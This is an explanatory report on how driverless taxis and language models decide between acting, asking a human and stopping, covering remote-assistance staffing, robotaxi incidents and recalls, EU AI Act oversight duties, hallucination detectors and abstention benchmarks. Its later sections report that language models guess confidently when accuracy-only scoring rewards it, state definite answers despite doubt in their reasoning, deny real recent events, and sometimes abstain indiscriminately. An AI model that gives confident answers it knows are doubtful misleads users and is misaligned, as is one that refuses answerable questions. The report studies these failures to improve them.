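Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told the senator that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. That is at least 43 vehicles per agent if the whole fleet is on the road. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The agents don't watch the vehicles continuously. When a vehicle sends a request, an available agent with the right training answers it, usually within seconds, and then returns to a common pool. A specialist team in the US handles collisions and talks to the police.

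Tesla also allows remote driving, but only as a last resort. Its operators can take control of a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph, for example to move it out of a dangerous position. Waymo has a more limited tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but says it has never used the tool outside training. In its filing to the regulator, Tesla (2026) argues that US-based operators know local driving rules better and have more reliable connections. Tesla does not give the number of operators in either the filing or its letter to the senator.

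The table combines the companies' letters with later answers published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Latency here is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the operator. A dash means neither source gives a figure.

| Company | Operators' location | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | – |
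| Tesla | Texas, California | – | – |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | – | – |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | – |
| Nuro | US | 200 ms | – |
| Zoox | US | – | 333 ms |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car moves 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 8.7 metres at 65 mph, which is a good reason to limit remote driving to low speeds. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a safe latency for remote assistance.

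The office also criticises Waymo for the longer delay to the Philippines. An extra 100 milliseconds each way would matter to a remote driver, but it matters much less to an agent who needs several seconds to study the scene and answer. Waymo's figures exclude the time a request waits for a free agent, which can be far longer than the transmission delay.

Aurora and Motional say their vehicles can reach a safe state without help. Aurora (2026) says that if one of its driverless lorries requested help and got no answer, it would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. If a Motional car loses its connection while an agent is helping it, the car stops or stays stopped in a safe position. The company can send staff to the car if nobody can solve the problem remotely.

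Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company published error rates, so the letters contain no evidence on whether the longer shifts lead to more mistakes.

### When many vehicles ask at once

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, so outsiders can't calculate how close the staff are to their limit. An example with assumed numbers shows what happens when the staff are pushed past that limit.

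Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request. Together they clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 requests are waiting. A new request then has to wait

600 / 140 ≈ 4.3 minutes

before an agent opens it. If arrivals then drop to 100 a minute, the queue shrinks by 40 a minute and takes another 15 minutes to clear.

If vehicles sent requests independently at an average of 100 a minute, the number in any one minute would have a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so chance alone would almost never cause a surge above 140. But the vehicles in a fleet run the same software with the same thresholds, so anything that triggers a request from one of them, such as a flood or failed traffic lights, is likely to trigger one from every other vehicle that encounters it. Waymo (2026) described such a surge to the California regulator.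 After a power cut in San Francisco, its cars sent requests at darkened traffic lights and waited for answers.

The example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In practice, a waiting car sends no new requests, which limits the queue. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive for five minutes between requests. At first they send 200 requests a minute, but the queue stops growing once 300 cars are standing still, because the other 700 send the 140 a minute that the agents can answer. The waiting time then levels off at under two minutes, but nearly a third of the fleet is stationary.

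Handling 200 requests a minute would take at least 100 agents, and most of the extra 30 would have little to do on an ordinary day. Answering the question once for all the affected cars can be cheaper. Waymo says it can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This is more efficient when the decision is correct, but a wrong decision would affect every car in the area.

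Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers, which keeps the queue short in normal conditions. This doesn't help when the car must not decide alone, which is likely to happen more often in unfamiliar situations. The event that stops the cars can also reduce the number of people available to help them. For instance, a network failure could stop cars on the road and cut off an operations centre at the same time.

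### What a handover message must contain

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. These findings, from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), are preliminary, and the board has not yet determined the cause.

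Every company assured Senator Markey that its vehicles ignore unsafe advice. This protects against dangers the vehicle can detect itself, such as a cyclist on the suggested path, but it is unreliable when the vehicle requests advice because it can't determine whether a danger exists. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection contributed. The agent's location rules out overseas staffing as the explanation.

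A message to a remote assistant should therefore contain:

- the question, and what in the scene prompted it
- a current view of the surroundings, with its age, so that the agent doesn't judge an old image
- what the vehicle is doing now and what it will do if no answer comes
- the possible answers, including "can't tell", and what the vehicle will do after each one.

In the school bus case, waiting unnecessarily would have caused a short delay, while driving on wrongly could have killed a child. A system could require a second agent to confirm any answer that permits the more dangerous action. If each agent wrongly clears 5% of such cases and their errors are independent, both would do so in 0.25%. Two agents who look at the same poor image will often make the same mistake, so the real benefit would be smaller. If every request needed two answers, the 70 agents in the queue example could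 handle only 70 requests a minute.

Motional's cars send a proposed plan along with the question, and the agent can approve it or suggest another. This saves time, but an agent in a hurry may approve a bad plan that they would not have drawn up themselves.

A driver in a moving car has no time for much detail. The alarm has to get their attention, tell them to take over and, ideally, indicate where the danger is. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) tested explanations for automatic braking on 64 people in a simulator. Participants drove poorly when the car announced only what it was doing, such as "The car is braking". They drove better when it gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead". With both messages, they drove most safely but liked the experience less. The experiment didn't involve a full handover, but it suggests that a short reason is worth including.

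Most out-of-distribution detectors can't provide a reason for the handover, because their scores don't identify what is unusual. A handover message would need a second source for that, such as a sensor check that finds a dirty lens or an object detector that marks the part of the road where its predictions are uncertain.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these design questions a legal matter. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to

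- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

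Another article, Article 26, requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which come under their own safety laws.

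The wording about a safe state matters because cutting the power can be dangerous, as with the robot arm that drops its load. The developer therefore has to provide a fallback that the button can trigger. The article doesn't require an out-of-distribution detector, although one could help people notice anomalies. It also doesn't set response times or staffing levels, so a provider that relies on human oversight has to work out how many people it needs and how quickly they can respond.

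## What driverless taxis show

Driverless taxis are the largest public test of machines that must choose between acting, requesting human help and stopping. Waymo's driverless fleet had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go had driven more than 240 million kilometres with nobody at the wheel.

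The companies rarely disclose what set off a stop or a request for help. Recall reports filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), have a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank in two of its 2026 reports. Outsiders can sometimes work out whether a car noticed a hazard, but not how a detector scored the scene or where the threshold was. The incidents are therefore evidence about the detector, threshold, fallback and human helpers as a whole, not about any particular detector.

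### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights on, the Cyprus Mail reported.

Three days later, Waymo published its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote agent before it goes. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many requests arrived at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo then paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The service resumed a day later.

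Waymo's engineers had written a rule for dark traffic lights, so a single one was a familiar input. The unfamiliar part was that thousands of lights failed together, which a detector that scores one intersection at a time cannot recognise. Requesting confirmation was sensible for each car on its own, but every request made the other cars wait longer. A threshold that suits a small outage therefore produces too many requests in a large one. This is consistent with Waymo's account that it introduced the requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and that they worked in smaller outages.

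Waymo responded with a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark intersections "more decisively". In effect, the cars now proceed on their own in cases where they used to send a request to an agent. How much this reduces safety depends on how often the agents had disagreed with the cars' decisions. Waymo's account doesn't include that figure, the number of requests or the number of blocked streets.

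The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered other possible causes. The mobile network might have failed along with the power, the cars might have rejected every suggestion the agents made, or Waymo might have been bad at sorting and assigning requests. The company's explanation fits the last of these best, though it doesn't exclude the others. Smith also noticed in pictures from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers the oldest request first may then release a car that can't move because the car in front of it is still waiting for help.

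Smith also objects to the way the cars waited. He has argued for four years that the SAE standard should set a lower limit on what counts as a minimal risk condition. If a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks it arguably belongs at level 3, where the system may rely on a person, rather than level 4.

In the Cyprus Mail article, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wanted federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe. Both said companies should have to meet further permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

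California has since tightened its own rules. Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The rules also set new standards for remote staff, according to Sierra Daily News. These changes should help a fire crew whose way is blocked. But the 30-second limit applies to calls from officials, not to requests from the cars, so it would not have prevented the backlog.

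### The Wuhan malfunction

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at at least 100, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police said nobody was hurt. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) mentions minor collisions.

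HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated road with lorries speeding past on both sides. He said that the emergency button didn't connect him to anyone and that the phone on the rear screen kept hanging up. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder, but he was too afraid to get out until the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived. The article also describes a woman whom a passing police officer helped out of her car.

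Reports give two accounts of the cause. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, relaying Nikkei Asia and Reuters, says that, according to preliminary findings, a Baidu engineer caused the stoppage by ordering moving cars to stop where they were in order to collect data. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says instead that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety routine that stopped them on the spot. As of early September, Baidu had not published the cause or explained what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily.

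If the engineer's command was to blame, no detector failed, and the cars carried out a command they should have rejected in moving traffic. If the connection failed, the cars detected a real fault but responded badly. A fallback that lets each car find a safe stopping place on its own would have helped in both cases, as long as it also applied to remote commands. The passenger's car eventually reached the shoulder, so at least one car was physically able to do this.

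A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires the car's own system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and forbids it from leaving the problem to remote staff. The government had already stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 星岛头条's *百度「萝卜快跑」停驶事故后 据报中国暂停发放自动驾驶汽车牌照* (2026). Apollo Go returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August. In one of them, Caidian, users could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

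### Floods and smoke

The cars in San Francisco and Wuhan stopped too readily, but Waymo's recalls mostly concern cars that kept going when they should have stopped. A recall here is a formal report of a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars, so it can address the defect itself by updating their software or restricting where they drive.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, describes this behaviour as a defect in all 3,791 vehicles it covers, which might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

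The detector had therefore worked, and the error was in the car's response. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle, and a car that stopped for every puddle on a fast road would endanger the traffic behind it. But the water's depth can't be judged from its surface, and a car can become uncontrollable in deep water. A car that can't distinguish deep water from a puddle should stop before reaching it, preferably off the road, and ask a human for help.

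Waymo's immediate remedy was to narrow the operational design domain. From the same day, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. In May it was still working on a permanent fix. That month it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restrictions covered only higher-speed roads, so they may not have applied to those streets.

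Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke could confuse its cars. Campbell (2026), in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, adds that NHTSA had recently called on the industry to improve how driverless cars respond in emergencies. Smoke degrades images much as fog did for the landing camera, but it also often means there is a fire nearby, with fire engines and hoses in the road. A car that stops where it is could get in the way.

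### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had the most trouble with freeway construction zones. The table combines Waymo's first recall report on these zones, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), with later events reported by CBS News and AutoSpies.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
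| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway trips resume from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California bans driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
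| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall over closed lanes |

In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, according to Waymo's report, the cars may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better detection would correct only the first problem, because a car that drives between cones to avoid another hazard may already have recognised the cones.

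The June update addressed both problems. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, which is a sensible response to an uncertain detection. In May, passenger Elliot Slade had told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone despite the signs and lights, while police pursued it. Other changes let remote agents help more.

There were eleven incidents in the six weeks to 9 November, so the update didn't solve the problem. We can't tell whether it helped, because none of these reports gives the number of construction zones the cars passed correctly before and after the update.

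California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 and another that tried to pass highway patrol officers during a "traffic break" on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it. The first time Hogan encountered one, he was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. That is a good default for a driverless car too, because it can do the same without knowing what a traffic break is.

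Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It suspended freeway trips in every city where it offered them, though it kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes the company calling the new recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". In late November 2026, the ban was still in force and Waymo was working on a remedy. The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work.

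### Moving off too soon

On the same day as the second closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another recall over intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. AutoSpies describes the crash that led to it, on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

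Waymo's cars had already shown a similar weakness around school buses. US drivers must wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that Waymo cars that had stopped or were about to stop for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had finished its stop. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations, including one with a pupil still in the road.

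Waymo said an update in November 2025 had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. The school district counted at least five violations after the company said it had fixed the problem. The case in which a remote agent wrongly told a car that a bus had no active signals followed in January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had failed in nearly 3,000 vehicles. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo had deployed the remedy.

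A detector of unfamiliar inputs would not necessarily have prevented either kind of accident. The cars had recognised the officer or the bus, and an empty intersection looks ordinary. The cars lacked a strict enough condition for restarting. Losing sight of an officer is not evidence that the officer has changed the instruction, so the car should stay stopped until someone waves it on. The officer may have left, so after a while the car should ask a remote agent. That agent needs to know that the car stopped because of an officer, since the current image may show only a clear road.

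### Stops that cause harm

The most serious injury linked to a robotaxi's fallback happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. In its recall report, Cruise said that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and had therefore tried to leave the lane.

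After a collision, a driverless car should place less confidence in its model of its surroundings, because the impact may have damaged a sensor and a person may be lying where no sensor can detect them. Staying still until someone has checked can block a lane, but it would have spared the pedestrian the injuries she suffered when the car moved again. Cruise lost its California permits for driverless testing and commercial service, according to the California State Assembly, and later closed its robotaxi business.

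Unnecessary braking can injure people too. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox after two of its test vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind. Both riders had minor injuries. The vehicles were responding to false alarms, and they braked too abruptly for the riders to react. A company can reduce this danger by making its cars brake more gently when the evidence for an obstacle is weak, but a car will then hit harder if the obstacle is real.

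People also stop the cars on purpose. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that placing a traffic cone on a driverless car's bonnet immobilised it until someone removed the cone. The protesters wanted to set off the alarm, and Tramèr's definition of a good detector doesn't cover that kind of attack. The car can't ignore the cone, because it might be blocking a sensor, so the company has to send someone or go without the car.

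### Crash rates

The companies respond to criticism of these incidents by citing their own crash statistics. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). Its figures in late 2025 were 91% and 80%, according to BGR. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in November 2026 that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026).

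All of these figures come from the companies themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) gives Waymo's claim some support. The newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. But a falling rate doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers. The California State Assembly's count of 927 crashes that autonomous vehicle companies reported to NHTSA in 12 months doesn't provide that comparison either, because it would need to be set against the miles driven and the severity of each crash.

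Even if Waymo's figures are exactly right, they reveal little about how its cars handle unfamiliar situations. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 is unusual and that people crash equally often on ordinary and unusual miles. A robotaxi has 82% fewer crashes than people on ordinary miles but 20 times as many on unusual ones. Its overall rate, relative to a human driver's, is

0.9999 × 0.18 + 0.0001 × 20 ≈ 0.182

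which is still a reduction of about 82%. The robotaxi would prevent a great many injuries in this example, and replacing it with human drivers would be a mistake. But a regulator who looked only at the average could not tell that it was dangerous around floods or construction workers.

Many of the failures also don't count as crashes. Waymo reported no collisions in the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall, and a robotaxi that holds up an ambulance in a blackout doesn't raise the crash rate. To judge whether the cars act on their own, request help and stop at the right times, outsiders would need to know how many construction zones, floods and dark intersections the cars encountered, how often they requested help, and how long they waited for it. Smith also wants Waymo to explain after each incident what happened and why, what it still doesn't know, and when it has put its remedies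 in place.

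## Language models and software agents

Waymo could name a condition that its cars handled badly, such as a flooded lane, and keep them away from it. It is much harder to say what lies outside the training distribution of a large language model, which learns from a large part of the public web. Almost any long question is a new sequence of words, yet the model answers many of them correctly. It also never learned the answers to some questions that look ordinary.

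### Familiar questions with unknown answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays are common in web text, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would be unlikely to flag the question.

They also derive a minimum rate for such errors after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. The share of facts that appear only once in the data is a standard estimate of how much is missing from the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

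Kalai and colleagues list out-of-distribution prompts as another cause of errors, but it is hard to separate this cause from others. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while R1, a related model that reasons step by step, correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training data, the error came mainly from the way V3 works rather than from the question being unfamiliar.

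Researchers usually test whether the model knows the answer and whether the request is clear enough to have one. Some models also work as agents, which use tools to run commands, edit files or send messages. For an agent, it matters too whether the user has authorized an action and whether anyone can undo it.

### Signals of uncertainty

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Low probabilities can mean that the model is uncertain about the facts, but they can also mean that there are many ways to phrase the same fact. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability of one answer.

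Another option is to have the model state its confidence. In a method called P(True), the prompt shows the model its answer alongside other candidates it generated, and the score is the probability it assigns to the word "True". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work finding that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. But *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which confidence expressed in words was unreliable and generalized badly.

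A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is correct. It takes little compute to run but needs labelled examples for training, and it works less well on kinds of question those examples didn't cover.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, look for disagreement in meaning. Their method has three steps:

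1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The detector computes the entropy over the groups.

The simplest version of the detector uses the same entropy formula as an ensemble, with each group's share of the answers as its probability.

One of their example questions is which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is the mutant KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes says G12D. If the model answered ten times and worded each answer differently, the entropy over the exact wordings would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, regardless of what the answers meant.

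| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All say G12C | 0 bits |
| 7 say G12C, 3 say G12D | 0.88 bits |
| Four different targets, named 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | 1.85 bits |
| All say G12D | 0 bits |

The figure for the second row is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, a system would pass the two middle cases to a person and answer the other two, even though its answer in the last case is wrong every time. Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't help with consistent errors, such as a misconception learned from the training data. An ensemble fails in the same way when all its networks make the same mistake.

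Ten samples can also fail to reveal inconsistency by chance. A model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will give the same answer in all ten samples about 35% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, search queries and arithmetic word problems, using models from three families. The method's AUROC for predicting wrong answers averaged 79.0% over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 69.8% for P(True), 69.1% for token entropy and 68.7% for a probe. The models date from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller today.

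The grouping can also fail. One model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different answers and flagged the question. An ambiguous question can also cause high entropy. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives the example "When did the war end?", which has a different answer for each war. The system should then ask the user which war they mean, because an expert reviewer would not know either.

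Sampling and comparing several answers takes a lot of compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, so ten answers require 45 comparisons. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids most of this computation by training a probe to predict the entropy from the activations behind a single answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) objects that small changes to a model can shift the probabilities of its answers and make the entropy unreliable. It would therefore be wise to set the threshold again after updating the model.

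### AbstentionBench

These scores are useful only if high values trigger some action. A chatbot usually has no separate monitor, so the model itself has to decline, express doubt or ask for details, which researchers call abstention.

Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta tested it on 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out something essential. For example, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg/kg of a drug and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, they took standard exam questions and deleted everything before the final sentence.

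The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. It ranged from nearly 100% on one set of famous unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. A smaller language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which is accurate enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

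A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without causing many more refusals of answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness, but a developer can add such a prompt in minutes.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where they were more accurate on questions that had an answer. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it and then solved the resulting problem.

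Raising one of these models' reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made its answers more accurate but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Kirichenko and colleagues found mixed results when they varied the effort setting of OpenAI's o1.

The written reasoning often expressed doubt, but the model gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so. If that is right, part of the problem is failing to act on a signal that is already present, as when a Waymo car detected deep water and drove on. A monitor could check the reasoning for signs of doubt, but including the reasoning also produced more false alarms, particularly for a model trained to criticise its own work at length.

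The rewards used in training may reduce abstention. The developers of the Tülu 3 models published a version from each stage of training, and abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Different rewards might reverse this. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that favouring efficient reasoning improved abstention.

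### Newer models

*AbstentionBench* tested models from 2025 and earlier. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. In a second version of each question, a wrong option replaced the right answer.

| Models | Abstained when the right answer was present |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra and Sol | 0.0% and 0.2% |
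| Gemini models | 6.0–6.4% |
| Claude models | 36.1–48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

A model that recognised the right answer should abstain far more often once that answer is gone. On average, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points. The two largest increases, for Astra (from 63% to 74%) and Claude Fable 5.1, were the only statistically significant ones. A small increase is understandable if the model didn't know the answer in the first place. But the two 5.6 models picked an option almost every time, including when every option was wrong.

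These results make it risky to judge a model by how often it abstains. Astra abstains often enough to look cautious, but in this test it would have abstained on most of the same questions whether or not they had a correct option. An operator who sent every abstention to an expert would pay for the review of many questions that did have one.

Models can also decline in ways that mislead the user. Telling someone that a recent event never happened leaves them worse off than saying "I don't know". *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on questions about material published after a cut-off date. Without a search tool, models denied the question's premise in 32% of their responses to unanswerable questions. With one round of search, the share fell to 14%.

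Most of these tests label whether a question can be answered at all, not whether the model being tested can answer it. *Knowing When to Quit* separates questions that nobody could answer from those that a particular model will get wrong. This distinction resembles the one between OOD inputs and model scope. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that *AbstentionBench* has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. A model therefore loses marks if it declines an answerable question that is too hard for it, even though declining is sensible.

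### Why scoring encourages guesses

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, blame the tests developers use to compare models. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

Suppose model A answers all of 100 questions and gets 30 right. Model B gets 28 right and 22 wrong, and abstains on 50. A has the higher accuracy, 30% to 28%, although it makes more than three times as many errors. If a point were subtracted for each error, A would score −40 and B would score 6.

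The peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The o4-mini model had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

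Their remedy is to print the scoring rule in the question. The preprint proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. If *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering. This is Chow's rule turned into exam instructions. Under such rules, GPT-5-mini comes out ahead of o4-mini.

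Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

### Replies to the incentive argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a language model never chooses between answering and abstaining, because it only computes the next token. On this view, rewards can change the style of its text but not its need to produce some. But "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training can make it more probable. The range from 0% to 63% in the Arctic test suggests that models now differ widely in this respect. The objection better supports a warning that a model can learn to say "I don't know" without saying it at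 the right times.

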